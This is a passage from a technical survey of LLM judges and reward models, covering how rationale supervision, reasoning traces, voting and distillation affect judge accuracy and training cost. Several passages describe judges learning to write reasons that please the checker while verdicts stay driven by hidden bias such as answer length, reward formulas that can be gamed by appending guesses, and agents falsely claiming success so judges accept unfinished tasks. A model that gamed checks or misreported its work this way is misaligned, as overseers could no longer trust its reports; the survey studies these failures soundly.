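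The comparison may also favor Gemini 3 Pro, because it wrote the reference rationales, graded the matches, and was one of the 20 judges tested. It had the lowest spurious rate on every benchmark (5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6%), and GPT-5 with thinking came second each time (11.7%, 3.4% and 6.9%). Some of Gemini's lead is presumably real, but a model that grades against its own rationales probably favors arguments like its own.

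The references for RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference were also written to justify a known result. Those datasets contain only labels, so the team told Gemini which answer had won and instructed it to explain why. If it found no important difference, it was to fall back on tone, brevity or formatting. When Gemini judged PPE-Preference without seeing the labels, it agreed with them on only 62.7% of pairs, so on more than a third of pairs the reference justifies an answer that Gemini would have rejected. Explanations written this way worked badly for Mahan and colleagues' judge on unfamiliar prompts, and here they are the standard for a good reason.

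HelpSteer3's references are better grounded, because people wrote comments on each pair and Gemini only merged them. On this dataset, human annotators repeated Gemini's matching for 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales, and Gemini's decisions scored an F1 of 0.90 against theirs. This small check supports the matching step but doesn't test the references.

Lai and colleagues accept that a verdict can have several valid justifications and that strict matching could penalise unexpected ones. They argue that this problem is mostly theoretical because the strongest models rarely fail the check. The results for GPT-5 and Claude support this argument, since neither model comes from Google. Agreement among frontier models is weaker evidence about people's reasons, though, and a stricter comparison with human reasons gave very different results.

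### Matching a list of human reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses the same HelpSteer3 comments but has GPT-5 split them into separate points, each concrete enough to check, instead of merging them into one explanation. The judge lists its own reasons, and another model matches the two lists one to one, so one broad remark can't count for several points. The score is the share of human points that the judge's reasons match.

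In the paper's example, a user asks for advertisements of up to 100 characters for an app called Tips, with the message that people should play in advance to relieve stress. The human reviewers preferred answer B and made four points: answer A never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, while B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3-mini credited B for its emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters", and recovered none of the reviewers' points. o3 counted the characters, identified the missing name and the missing idea, and recovered three of the four points.

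The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the points human reviewers raised. This seems to conflict with the idea that strong judges converge on one set of reasons, but the two tests differ in strictness. A rationale can state the main reason and pass Lai and colleagues' check while missing most of the reviewers' points.

For training, the paper multiplies the outcome reward by a measure called average precision, which also takes the order of the judge's reasons into account:

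$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{reason } k \text{ matches}]$$

$|R_h|$ is the number of human points, and $P@k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match one. If there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons out of three match, the $P@k$ values at those positions add up to $1 + 2/3$, and dividing by four gives a reward of 0.42. If the second and third match instead, the reward falls to 0.29. Judges therefore learn to put the important reasons first.

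The formula does not penalize a false or irrelevant reason at the end of the list, and the training runs set no limit on the number of reasons. The judge could therefore add guesses after its best points and gain if one matches.

The team trained a 30-billion-parameter judge both with the outcome-only reward and with the combined reward, then used DeepSeek-R1 to do the matching. Outcome-only training lowered the share of human points recovered from 25.1% to 21.1%, while the combined reward raised it to 37.2%. Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it with the other give a reader little to check. Outcome-only training raised the proportion of such reasons from 18% to 62%, while the combined reward cut it to almost zero.

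The policy rewarded by the judge trained on both signals scored higher on Arena-Hard v2 than the policy rewarded by the outcome-only judge. The gain was clear in creative writing (69.1 against 62.0) but within the margin of error on hard prompts (21.2 against 19.1).

### Learning from a few human critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives a judge extra reward when its core arguments overlap with a person's, but only if its verdict is right. On HelpSteer3, this beat outcome-only training for both of the small judges tested. Methods like this need human explanations, which most preference datasets lack.

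Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, spread such critiques further. Of their 60,000 training pairs, 12,000 had human critiques. From these, one model learned to write a rubric for a new pair, listing the points that a good critique should cover. A second model learned to label how the judge handles each point: covered, missing or misstated. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the counts of the three labels, the score is

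$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A judge that covers two of four points, misses one and misstates one scores 0.57. If it missed both of the last two, it would score 0.67, so misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. A right verdict gets a reward of $1 + \lambda q$, where $q$ is this score, and a wrong verdict gets 0. A right verdict whose reasons score 0 still gets a reward of 1, whereas R-Align gives it no reward.

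EnGRICH also uses the labels on pairs where every sampled judgement picks the wrong answer and GRPO would learn nothing. It shows the judge one failed critique and the labelled rubric, without revealing the correct answer, and lets it try again. If the new verdict is right, the new judgement replaces the failed one.

In a judge with 12 billion parameters, removing the bonus raised the share of correct verdicts whose critiques agreed poorly with the human ones from 17.1% to 25.8%. This measure is close to spurious correctness, with human critiques as the standard. Qwen3.7-Max built the reference rubrics for training and GPT-5.5 graded the critiques, which separates the roles better than the R-Align study did.

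The gains from policy training were modest. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained against the EnGRICH judge scored 21.4 on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, compared with 19.2 for the policy trained against the outcome-only judge and 15.2 before training. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the EnGRICH policy's score rose from 84.8 to 87.1, while the outcome-only policy's fell to 83.7.

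### Checking reasons without a reference

A rationale can differ from every reference and still be good. DeCert, the method in *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026), therefore checks the rationale against the two answers. It splits the rationale into claims and gives the rationale three scores.

*Soundness* depends on whether the evidence supports each claim and whether each inference follows. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it rests on. *Coverage* is the weighted share of the important issues in the comparison that the rationale addresses with valid claims. Another model lists those issues without seeing the rationale or the verdict. *Decision support* depends on whether the verdict still holds in the worst case, where every weighted criterion on which the rationale establishes nothing favours the other answer. The overall quality is the cube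 root of the product of the three scores, so one low score lowers it even if the other two are high.

The refund emails show how this works with DeCert's weights for general requests, which are 0.30 each for correctness and instruction following, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose the order number falls under completeness and the word limit under instruction following, with importance 3 and 2 in the list of issues. All three rationales below pick email A.

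| Rationale | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions only the order number | 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Miscounts A at 75 words, so A meets the limit; the emails are otherwise level | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Admits that A breaks the limit; the emails are otherwise level | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.78 |

The candid rationale scores much higher than the other two, although an outcome-only reward would score all three the same. Its support for A is still just under one half, because the weights penalize a broken word limit slightly more than a missing order number. The same rationale ending in a verdict for B would score 0.81. So the scores depend on weights chosen in advance, and a reader who disagrees with those weights will disagree with some rankings.

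Sun and colleagues use the scores to build 8,000 training pairs. When the sampled judgements disagree, the judge learns to prefer a correct verdict to a wrong one. About 3,000 of the pairs come from cases where all the judgements reach the correct verdict, and from these the judge learns to prefer the best-supported rationale to the worst-supported.

DeCert's judge was trained without human reasons, yet it improved on the atomic human points described earlier, which is a good sign for the method. It scored 0.262, against 0.221 for a version trained without the rationale pairs and 0.206 for the base model. However, a language model still produces the list of issues, so the judge is not penalised for missing an issue that the model overlooked.

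### What the four methods gain

The methods differ in what they compare a rationale with and how severely they treat a bad one. They also differ in how they handle invented faults, the problem that led Shao and colleagues to train a second verifier for proofs.

| Method | What the check compares the rationale with | Treatment of a right verdict with poor reasons | Cost of adding an invented reason |
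|---|---|---|---|
| R-Align | One reference explanation, usually written by Gemini | No reward | The whole rationale should fail |
| Matching human reasons | A list of separate human points | Reward shrinks with the match, down to zero | None, if it comes last |
| EnGRICH | A rubric learned from human critiques | Keeps the basic reward, loses the bonus | None, unless it misstates a rubric point |
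| DeCert | The two answers and a model's list of issues | Ranks below a better-supported right verdict | Lowers soundness |

Each paper reports that supervising the rationales also improves accuracy. The next table gives average accuracy in each paper's own tests. The tests differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Method and judge | Outcome-only training | With rationale supervision |
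|---|---|---|
| R-Align, 8B | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| R-Align, 14B | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| Matching human reasons, 14B | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Matching human reasons, 30B | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| EnGRICH, 4B | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| EnGRICH, 12B | 67.4% | 70.3% |
| DeCert, Llama 8B | 51.2% | 54.8% |
| DeCert, Qwen3 8B | 60.9% | 64.1% |

The gains are mostly around three points, and they look smaller when other teams test the method. Li and colleagues reimplemented the matching of human reasons and found it no better than outcome-only training. Both scored 65.9% with the 4B judge, and with the 12B judge reason matching scored 66.6% against 67.4% for outcome-only training. The comparison somewhat favoured outcome-only training, which used all 60,000 pairs, while reason matching could use only the 12,000 with human critiques. Sun and colleagues tested the published 8B judge from R-Align, which averaged 60.7% on their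 benchmarks, while their own outcome-only judge, trained from the same base model on far fewer pairs, averaged 60.9%.

### Better reasoning, or better text for the checker

A judge that earns reward for its rationale might learn to examine the answers more carefully, or it might learn which reasons the checker scores highly and keep choosing as before. Either change would lower the spurious rate.

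*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* gives the clearest example of a judge writing for the checker. Rewarding the judge only for matching human reasons, without the outcome reward, led to verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Training had improved the list of reasons without tying it to the decision. Multiplying the reward for matching reasons by the outcome reward fixed the contradiction, but a judge can also earn this combined reward by writing reasons that did not determine its choice.

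The same paper tested its judge on creative writing, with comments from a different group of annotators. The share of the annotators' points that the judge recovered rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%, compared with a rise of 12 percentage points on HelpSteer3, where the judge had trained. Much of what it learned therefore seems specific to what HelpSteer3's reviewers tend to mention. However, outcome-only training lowered the creative writing figure to 16.8%, so the combined reward at least prevented a decline. R-Align has no comparable test. Gemini produced R-Align's references for both training and evaluation, so a judge could score well by picking up Gemini's habits.

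Two other results are harder to explain if the critiques merely satisfied the checkers. Accuracy rose on benchmarks that the checkers did not help label. Li and colleagues also gave critiques from EnGRICH and the other judges to two other language models, which used them to revise answers in mathematics, code and open-ended tasks. EnGRICH's critiques led to larger improvements, as one would expect if they identified real faults.

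The most direct evidence comes from a test in which Sun and colleagues edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, for instance by removing an error, and checked whether the rationale changed accordingly. For the Llama judge, DeCert raised the share of rationales with an updated assessment from 64.5% to 88.9% and cut the share that repeated a claim no longer true from 34.0% to 11.1%, an improvement that would not occur if the judge were reciting stock reasons. Judges trained with the extra rationale pairs also got more pairs right in both orders (52.9% against 46.7% on RM-Bench), so answer position, an irrelevant cue, probably had less influence on their verdicts.

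Sun and colleagues state that none of this establishes that the rationales reflect how the model decides. The edits test whether the text responds to the evidence, and a model trained to explain verdicts it did not reach could also pass that test. The label-swapping tests from work on ordinary judges would be more informative, especially if run on the same judge before and after rationale training, but the four papers' main experiments don't include them.

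Without such a test, supervising rationales could make some biased judges harder to catch. If a judge that favours long answers writes "A is longer and more detailed", readers have reason to suspect the bias. After training, the same judge might still favour length but cite the order number and mention the broken word limit, and that rationale could pass all four checks.

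## Accuracy, stability and compute cost of reasoning before scoring

A training run may need thousands of written rationales at every step, and each one takes computation to generate. A scalar reward model only has to read each answer once. Developers mostly accept the extra computation because they expect better verdicts. Small judges improve a good deal when they reason first, but strong judges improve much less, and a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better policy.

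### Small judges improve by about ten points

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models as pairwise judges on RewardBench. Qwen3's long reasoning trace can be turned on or off, so they could compare the two modes using the same weights. They showed the judges every pair of answers in both orders, so a judge gained nothing by always favouring the first answer.

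They also tried four other ways of helping the judge with the trace switched off: seven solved examples in the prompt, a rubric for each type of question, a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and several judgements combined into one. The table shows accuracy for the largest judge, which has 4 billion parameters. The last column gives average computation relative to the plain judge.

| Help given to the judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
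|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Combined judgements | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning trace | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

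The trace gave the best average and used less computation than the examples or the combined judgements. The smaller judges also gained about ten points from it. Jayarao and colleagues put the extra computation at 1.3 to 2.9 times the plain judge's, but their figures include one case of 4.3 times, for the smallest judge on reasoning questions. The reference answers appear to need little computation partly because the count leaves out what Claude used to write them.

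Safety was the exception, with a rubric without a trace scoring almost eight points higher than a trace without a rubric, and almost thirteen points higher for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The safety rubrics describe a correct refusal as prompt, brief and free of harmful detail, and they penalize refusing a safe request. Where a developer can write the policy down, the judge without a trace, which needs less compute, may also be more accurate, and people can read its criteria even if it gives no reasons. The team didn't report results for a rubric and a trace together, so it isn't clear whether the two gains add up.

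Reasoning also causes errors on some items that the judge gets right without it. On hard chat, the 4-billion-parameter judge was right only with the trace on 22.5% of items and right only without it on 4.0%. The figures were 16.6% and 1.7% on reasoning questions, and 2.7% and 1.8% on ordinary chat, where the trace introduced about two-thirds as many errors as it corrected.

Even with the trace, the smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on hard chat and safety, which is worse than guessing. On reasoning questions, it also failed to give its verdict in the requested format 14% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the 4-billion-parameter judge.

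The trace also made verdicts steadier. After the order of the answers was swapped, the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict 83.4% of the time without the trace and 91.3% with it. After the worse answer was padded with extra words, it kept its verdict 73.9% of the time without the trace and 83.5% with it. But naming the supposed writer of an answer, such as ChatGPT or a human expert, affected the reasoning judge slightly more than the plain one on both kinds of chat. Other researchers have found that simple stock phrases can inflate the scores that language-model judges give.

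The gains carried over to 23 other languages, where average accuracy rose from 75.6% to 84.5%. Ordinary chat again barely moved.

### Strong judges improve less

The same pattern appears across judges of very different strength. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that developed DeCert, tested 27 judges on computer-use tasks, in which an agent clicks and types in ordinary software. The judge reads the agent's written steps and its last five screenshots, then decides whether the agent did what the user asked. Human annotators had labelled all 1,019 recordings.

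For four of the judges, the team measured what more reasoning added:

| Judge | Change in setting | Accuracy before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Reasoning off to on | 77.1% | +2.8 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Reasoning off to on | 85.8% | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Very high to maximum effort | 87.7% | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very high to maximum effort | 89.5% | +0.4 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the gain shrinks as judges get stronger, because the reasoning trace mainly makes up for what a weak model can't work out directly. The two Qwen rows support this. The two Claude rows are weaker evidence, because they compare a great deal of reasoning with slightly more and don't show how accurate either model would be with none. Accuracy near 90% on about 1,000 recordings has a standard error of almost one percentage point, so each of the smaller gains could be noise. But these gains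 are all in the same direction, and GPT-5.5's accuracy also rose steadily, from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at very high effort.

On 284 especially hard recordings, the best judge scored only 69.7%. Since 70% of those recordings were failures, a judge that always answered "fail" would have done as well. More deliberation seems unlikely to fix this. In about two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task, often because the agent claimed success in its closing message. Removing the agent's written steps and leaving the screenshots changed 22.7% of verdicts, about three times as many as changing which screenshots the judge saw.

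### Repeating the judgement

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. Sun and colleagues ran judges several times on identical recordings at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which adds moderate randomness. Between 6% and 9% of verdicts flipped, but overall accuracy hardly changed because flips in opposite directions cancelled out.

However, a policy in training learns from individual verdicts, so these flips cancel out less completely. If 6% to 9% of verdicts flipped independently, 39% to 53% of GRPO groups of eight would contain at least one flipped verdict. The real share is probably lower because flips presumably cluster on close cases, but the rewards in those cases would be nearly random.

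Taking the majority of several judgements makes the reward steadier. If a judge reaches its usual verdict 93% of the time, the majority of five judgements reaches it 99.7% of the time. On a close case, where the judge picks one side 60% of the time, the majority of five picks that side only 68% of the time.

Voting improves accuracy much less than it would if the judges' mistakes were independent. Three independent judges, each right 89.5% of the time, would reach a correct majority about 97% of the time. In the OSReward tests, a vote among the top three judges beat the best single judge by about one point, at several times the cost. The judges tend to fail on the same recordings. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was about 0.71 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, and models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company.

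At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of recordings, but the vote couldn't identify the correct verdict. Combining judgements from one small judge also did little in the study by Jayarao and colleagues, adding 0.9 points for three times the computation. DeepSeek-GRM gained a similar 1.1 points from 32 votes.

Extra computation can even increase error when it is used to give the judge more candidate answers. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analysed a simplified model in which a judge scores $k$ sampled answers and tends to select the one it scores highest. When the judge's criterion for a good answer is close to the true one, error falls as $k$ grows. When it is far off, error falls up to a certain $k$ and then rises, because a larger pool contains more answers that score well under the wrong criterion. They saw a similar turning point with real language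 models on grade-school mathematics.

### Scalar models against written judgements

Reasoning adds little for some judges and tasks, so scalar models remain competitive. *Open Rubric System* (2026) calls them the standard source of reward in training from human preferences. The table compares some published benchmark scores. Those for the Skywork models and GPT-4o come from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026).

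| Model | Form of output | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Score only | 93.7% | 82.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | Score only | 93.4% | 81.6% |
| RM-R1, 32B | Rubric or solution, then verdict | 91.4% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 86.7% | 72.5% |

The 4-billion-parameter scalar model beat a reasoning judge eight times its size on both benchmarks. This doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models learned from different data, and the Skywork developers curated theirs carefully. But it shows that a developer who only wants accuracy may gain more from better preference data than from longer judgements.

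Comparisons on RewardBench 2 and other recent benchmarks suggest that the relative performance of scalar and generative reward models depends on their size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Scaling them up to 70 billion brought only marginal gains, whereas generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. This is compatible with the finding that reasoning helps weak judges most, because a small judge can gain ten points by reasoning and still trail a small scalar model trained on good data.

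Which kind of model is more accurate also depends on the type of question. On *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which uses long answers, most of the best models were scalar. But on its mathematical reasoning questions, generative models exceeded 90% accuracy, while most scalar models reached about 70%. Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models for reasoning likewise finds that in some reasoning scenarios, generative models usually beat scalar ones built on the same base model, especially when selecting the best of several answers.

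Selecting the best answer is easier than training a policy because it requires only the order of the answers. *RRC* (2026) reports that generative reward models clearly outperform scalar models at ranking after training on the same preference data, but bring only marginal gains when their scores are used as rewards in reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this partly to training that teaches the judge which answer is better but not by how much.

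Reasoning makes this worse by pushing the probability of the verdict word close to 1. At 0.99998, the log-odds reward is $\log(0.99998/0.00002) \approx 10.8$. An answer gets roughly that reward whether it is slightly better or far better than the other, whereas the scalar model separated the two refund emails by only 0.4. *RRC* therefore builds the reward from a ranking of the answers.

Direct tests of policy training have given conflicting results. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compared two trained judges with 4 billion parameters each, one that reasoned before its verdict and one that gave only the verdict. Each judge trained a policy of the same size, and the researchers rated the policies in Elo points against a separate "gold" standard. The policy trained by the answer-only judge peaked at 961 points, and the one trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803. On the usual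 Elo scale, a gap of 158 points means the policy trained by the answer-only judge would win about 71% of comparisons.

The policy trained with the reasoning judge also declined after its peak, falling to 501 by step 460. This was below the 542 of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge that had never been trained to judge. The trained judge was therefore the better choice only if training stopped near the policy's peak. In a separate experiment with checkpoints from the reasoning judge's training, the paper reports that the most accurate checkpoint does not necessarily train the best policy.

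Two other studies favour written judgements. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps with different reward models, including an ordinary scalar model, a written judge and the paper's own method, LatentRM, a scalar model that learns hidden reasoning. After a correction for length, the LatentRM policy won 58.5% of comparisons against the ordinary scalar model's policy and 51.5% against the written judge's. It won 56.9% against the original policy, so training with the ordinary scalar model had apparently made the policy slightly worse. These results suggest that the written judge produced a better policy than the ordinary scalar model, but the two policies were not compared directly, and each reward model was used in only one training run.

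*SHE* (2025) describes a system that judges how relevant products are to a shopper's search. Reinforcement learning without a reward model gave a macro-F1 of 77.04 on 13,000 examples from online data. Adding a scalar reward model raised the score by 0.27 points, and adding a generative one raised it by 0.62. The 0.35-point difference between the two is about the size of the sampling noise expected from 13,000 examples.

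Including the Think-RM experiment, in which both short and long rationales beat a scalar model, written judgements did better slightly more often. But the margins are small, and the largest, 158 points, favours the answer-only judge. These results don't give developers a strong reason to expect that long reasoning will produce a better policy on ordinary chat.

### What one training step costs

The compute needed to reason before scoring is easier to predict than the benefit. Suppose a training step uses 256 prompts, the policy writes eight answers to each, and the judge writes 1,000 tokens per judgement. These sizes are not extreme.

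| Source of the reward | Judge calls | Tokens the judge writes |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 2,048 | None |
| One judgement per answer | 2,048 | 2.0 million |
| Five votes per answer | 10,240 | 10.2 million |
| Every pair of answers | 7,168 | 7.2 million |
| Every pair, five votes each | 35,840 | 35.8 million |

The pairwise rows count 28 pairs per prompt, each judged in one order. If the policy's answers average 500 tokens, the policy generates about one million tokens per step, so even the written judge that uses the fewest tokens generates twice as many as the policy. Comparing every pair with five votes takes 35 times as many tokens as the policy generates.

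A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read the judgements from one step with a single judgement per answer, and a run may have thousands of steps.

Measured as arithmetic operations, the extra work looks mild. Jayarao and colleagues estimate the operations for reading $L$ tokens and writing $T$ tokens with a formula whose main term is

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx N\,(4+2r)\,d^2\,(L+T)$$

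where $N$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the width of the model and $r$ is the expansion ratio inside each layer. A written token therefore costs about as much as a token the judge reads. Their judges had to read the question and both answers anyway, and even the plain judge wrote some text before its verdict, so a longer trace raised the total by less than a factor of two on average. The ratios are rough, because the paper lists the same input cost for all three model sizes, which the formula rules out.

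The operation count leaves out how fast the hardware can do the work. A model processes all the input tokens in one pass but writes one token per pass, so writing 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes in sequence. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that generative reward models are about 100 times slower and more compute-intensive than scalar ones, both in training and in use. The team therefore compared its data mixtures on scalar models and trained a generative one only with the best mixture.

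Written judgements slow the whole run much less than they slow the judging, because they are independent and can run in parallel. If one graphics processor writes 5,000 tokens a second across a batch of judgements, the 2.0 million tokens take about 410 processor-seconds, compared with perhaps 10 for the scalar model. Spread over 16 processors, the written judgements take 26 seconds. If the policy needs 100 seconds to write its answers and update its weights, the whole step takes 126 seconds with the written judge and 101 with the scalar model. The written judge uses 41 times as much processor time for judging, but the step lasts only 1.25 times as long.

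The probe judge likewise greatly reduced judging time but shortened the whole run only slightly. A developer can shorten the step further by judging the first answers while the policy is still generating the last ones.

Parallel judging saves time but not money, because the developer still pays for every processor-second. GRPO also can't update the policy until it has the rewards for a whole group, so a single 20,000-token judgement can hold up the step while the other processors sit idle. With five votes on every pair, the same 16 processors would need about 450 seconds for judging, and the step would take more than five times as long as with the scalar model.

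Judging all 1,019 computer-use recordings in OSReward with GPT-5.5, a commercial model, cost $45.44, or about 4.5 cents per verdict. At that rate, a training step with 2,048 verdicts would cost about $91, and a run of 1,000 steps about $91,000. The recordings include screenshots and long histories, so judging refund emails would cost much less per verdict. Sun and colleagues concluded that no judge was both reliable and cheap enough for training, and built their own.

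### Spending less while keeping the text

OS-Shepherd is a smaller judge that still writes its reasons. The team collected verdicts with reasoning from several strong judges and kept only the recordings on which nearly all the verdicts agreed. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on about 97,000 of these examples, then ran a short round of reinforcement learning on cases the model sometimes got wrong.

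Training raised the base model's accuracy from 76.7% to 86.1% overall, and from 39.4% to 60.2% on the hard recordings. Judging the full set cost $1.36. GPT-5.5 scored higher, at 89.5% overall and 67.3% on the hard recordings, but cost 33 times as much. The reinforcement learning stage limited responses to 512 tokens, which keeps the cost of each judgement predictable.

The model writes a short explanation with every verdict, but its training did little to check those explanations. It first learned to imitate explanations whose verdicts matched the label, and later training rewarded only the verdict.

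Other systems reason at length only on the cases that seem to need it. Jayarao and colleagues recommend a fast judge for routine comparisons and a reasoning judge for hard or safety-critical questions. In their survey, Liu and colleagues suggest cascades of checks that use different amounts of compute where a developer needs many verdicts quickly. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* combines scalar scoring and slower written reasoning in one reward model. All of these approaches need a way to tell which cases are hard.

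Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, let the judge's own consistency decide. Their system, E-GRM, first produces five short answers in parallel, with different sampling settings, and measures how many agree:

$$\text{Consensus}(x) = \frac{\max_y \text{Count}(y)}{5}$$

If at least four of the five answers match, E-GRM outputs the common answer and stops. Otherwise it writes several full chains of reasoning. A small scoring model, trained on quality ratings, scores each chain from 0 to 1, and E-GRM keeps the highest-scoring one.

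On the MATH competition problems, the system skipped reasoning for 58% of items. Xue and colleagues report that this cut the average delay by 62% and the number of operations by 49%, with no loss of accuracy. Their component tests imply smaller savings. Forcing the system to reason about every item raised operations by 49% and delay by 55%, so skipping saved about a third of each. Reasoning about every item also lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, possibly because a long argument gives the model more chances to abandon a correct answer to an easy problem. Replacing the scoring model with a majority vote lowered accuracy by 5.6 points.

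In the hypothetical training step above, a 58% skip rate would leave 860 of the 2,048 answers with a full judgement. If each of the five short answers took 10 tokens, the judge would write about 0.96 million tokens, less than half the original 2.0 million.

The consensus test is less reliable for verdicts than for mathematics. Answers to competition problems are mostly numbers or expressions, so five samples rarely agree by luck, but a verdict has only two possible values, A or B. A judge guessing at random would give the same verdict at least four times out of five in 12 of the 32 possible sequences, so it would skip the reasoning 37.5% of the time. Requiring all five samples to agree would reduce that to about 6%, but would also send more of the easy cases through the slower reasoning step.

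A judge can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. Suppose a judge favours long answers and gives five quick verdicts on the refund emails, all for A because it has 110 words. Since the verdicts agree, the judge never counts the words, and the policy gets a reward for breaking the 80-word limit. If the judge had reasoned first, it might have taken the limit into account.

In the example step, the skipped cases would leave 1,188 of the 2,048 rewards without a rationale. A developer could ask the judge to explain some of those verdicts afterwards, but such an explanation couldn't have produced the verdict. Having the judge reason before it gives a verdict on a random tenth of the confident cases would be more informative. It would add about 119,000 tokens to the step and show how often reasoning changes the quick verdict.

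## Replacing a written judgement with a cheaper score

A developer can also use distillation to avoid generating judgements during policy training. The judge writes a fixed number of judgements in advance, and a scalar model learns to reproduce their verdicts and then supplies the reward.

### Copying verdicts into a scalar model

The developer first collects pairs of answers like those the policy will write, and has the judge compare each pair, preferably several times. If the judge picks answer A in three of five judgements, the developer can save a plain win for A or the share of votes, $q = 0.6$. A scalar model $r$ then trains on the saved verdicts:

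$$\mathcal{L} = -q \log \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) - (1-q) \log \sigma\big(r(B) - r(A)\big)$$

With $q = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry loss from the first section, with the judge's verdict in place of a labeler's choice. With $q = 0.6$, the loss is lowest when A's score is $\log 1.5 \approx 0.4$ higher than B's, which is the gap between the two refund emails. If the saved label recorded only that A won, training would keep pushing the scores apart, even though the judge found the choice close.

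In the last step, the scalar model scores the policy's answers like any other reward model. The rationales never enter the loss, so the scalar model learns only from the judge's choices, even if the judge has learned to give sound reasons.

Replacing the judge's written judgements with a score greatly reduces the number of tokens generated. In the previous section's example, the judge wrote 2.0 million tokens in every training step. Labelling 20,000 pairs once, at 1,000 tokens each, takes 20 million tokens, about as many as the judge would write in ten steps.

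In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter scalar models, one on 20,000 GPT-4-labelled pairs from Prometheus and the other on 20,000 from JudgeLM. They estimate that the GPT-4 labels cost $364 and $296, respectively. On held-out pairs from the same datasets, the scalar models agreed with GPT-4 97.2% and 90.2% of the time. On RewardBench, they scored 52.2% and 57.5%, barely better than guessing.

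The scalar model's size alone doesn't explain its poor result on RewardBench, since Skywork's 4-billion-parameter scalar model did far better. The likelier cause is that the first model's training pairs were too different from RewardBench's. High agreement with the judge on familiar pairs is therefore weak evidence of how a scalar model will behave once the policy starts writing new kinds of answers.

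### What the number leaves out

Suppose the refund emails have two rules worth one point each:

| | Includes the order number | Under 80 words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Email B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A written judgement would name the rule that each email breaks. The totals are equal, so they don't show which rule failed, and the reward doesn't favour fixing one fault before the other. Even a scalar model that copied the totals perfectly would have this problem, because the judge discards the information when it adds up the points. With ten equally weighted rules, 45 different pairs of faults give a score of 8 out of 10. The probe judge described earlier avoids this by keeping one score per criterion.

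A scalar model trained only on a judge's total scores can learn to reward a different feature from the one the judge used. Suppose most emails in the training data that include an order number are also long. A scalar model that rewards length would then fit the totals almost as well as one that rewards including the number. If the judge's text is faithful, it would show which feature mattered to the judge, but the scalar model isn't trained on that text.

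### RecGPT-V2: a number trained on ranked verdicts

*RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that recommends products on Taobao, a Chinese shopping app. Its policy predicts what a shopper might want and writes short captions for the products. A judge evaluates each output on several qualities separately, then a final reviewer grades it Superior, Average or Bad. An output with even one serious defect is graded Bad.

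The team didn't use this judge directly in reinforcement learning because three grades are too coarse a signal and the multi-step evaluation needs too much compute. Their reward model starts as a copy of the judge. They replace the layer that produces text with a scalar head that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and train it on the ranked grades. For every output $y$ graded Superior or Average, the loss adds

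$$-\log \frac{e^{f(y)}}{e^{f(y)} + \sum_{y' \text{ graded lower}} e^{f(y')}}$$

where $f$ is the reward model's score. Suppose a batch contains one output of each grade, scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The Superior output's fraction is 0.45, and the Average output's fraction is 0.60, because only the Bad output ranks below it. The total loss is 1.32, and it falls if the model raises the Superior score or lowers the Bad one.

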